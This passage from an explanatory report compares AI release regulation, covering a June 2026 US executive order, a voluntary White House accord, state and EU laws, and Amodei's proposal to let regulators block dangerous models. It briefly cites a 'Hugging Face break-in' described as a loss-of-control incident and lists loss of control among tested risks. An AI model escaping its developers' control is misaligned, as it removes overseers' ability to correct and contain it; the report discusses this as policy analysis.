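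The federal measures are voluntary. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to develop a classified process for deciding which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government confidential access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The Internet Governance Project at Georgia Tech reports that the review period had been 90 days and that an earlier proposal considered rules comparable to those for approving medicines. Even a voluntary order can affect a release. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the federal government approved Sol's first users under the order. But when results are classified, outsiders can't compare them with the release decisions that follow.

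Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, promising internal controls and independent outside auditors. They face no legal penalty for breaking it.

| Instrument | Does it require testing? | Does it require publication? | Does it require action on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Mainly records for regulators | Yes; the Commission can restrict or recall a model |
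| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Yes, usually with outside evaluators | Report to the AI Office; public summary if necessary | Company must stop if it judges the risk unacceptable |
| California's SB 53 | Risk assessment, by methods the company chooses | Framework and summary of results | Company must follow its own framework |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Similar to California | Similar to California | Similar to California |
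| Illinois's SB 315, as Amodei describes such laws | Disclosure of the tests a company runs | Safety procedures and tests | None mentioned |
| US executive order, June 2026 | No; government review is voluntary | No; access is confidential | No |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Outside audits, without legal force | No enforceable duty | No enforceable duty |

Governments have also used powers not designed for AI testing. The US government suspended Fable 5 with an export-control directive. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A lawsuit can punish a company for ignoring a test result and so deter others, but it usually comes after the harm.

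### Amodei's proposal to let regulators block releases

Amodei argues that transparency laws made sense when nobody knew what form the risks would take. Rules written too early might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He believes the risks are now clear enough to regulate AI like aircraft.

Under Amodei's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test any model above a set amount of computing power. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks worse. A government agency or private organisations licensed by the government could run them. If the results showed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas, the government could block or reverse the release. In November, Amodei added limits on the speed of AI development and a legal requirement for embedded evaluators.

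The earlier worked example on the value of a test helps explain why the power to block a release matters. The test was worth nothing to a company that would never hold back its model, because the company added safeguards whatever the result. If a regulator with the same estimates of benefit and harm could block the release, the test would again be worth 1.76 units.

But regulators may not weigh benefits and harms this way, because they take the blame for a disaster and get little credit for a useful product. In the example, releasing the model with safeguards is better than holding it if the chance of danger is below 30 per cent. A regulator that counted only half the model's benefits would block it if the chance were above 15 per cent. Amodei acknowledges that regulators often lack the information to make such trade-offs well, but he thinks the danger now justifies the risk of error.

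Others distrust the company making the proposal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Large companies could afford compulsory tests more easily than small ones. Requiring tests only above a computing threshold would exempt most small developers, but not a new competitor trying to build a frontier model.

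IGP objects to government control itself. It sees the June order as part of a trend towards treating AI as a weapon, and compares this with the US government's decision in the 1970s to classify encryption as a weapon. That decision was part of a decades-long attempt to keep strong encryption from civilians. The Fable 5 suspension makes this worry more concrete, because critics believed that models already on the market could find the same flaws. Amodei wants the law to limit the blocking power to the listed risks and to protect companies against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Such protections would help only if a company could challenge an order quickly, since it can lose customers during a suspension of even a few weeks.

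The blogger thezvi is more worried that the rules would be too weak. He supports compulsory risk reports and audits but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop an unwilling company from gaming them. He also asks who would decide whether a report was good enough. If a regulator relied on evaluators who were chosen by the developer and had a week of black-box access, it would seldom have the evidence to justify blocking a model, even though it had the power to do so.

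Controlling releases would also fail to prevent some of the danger. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before public deployment, and the Hugging Face break-in later confirmed this. Amodei's November principles partly address this problem, because embedded evaluators and limits on the speed of development would apply while a company was still building a model.
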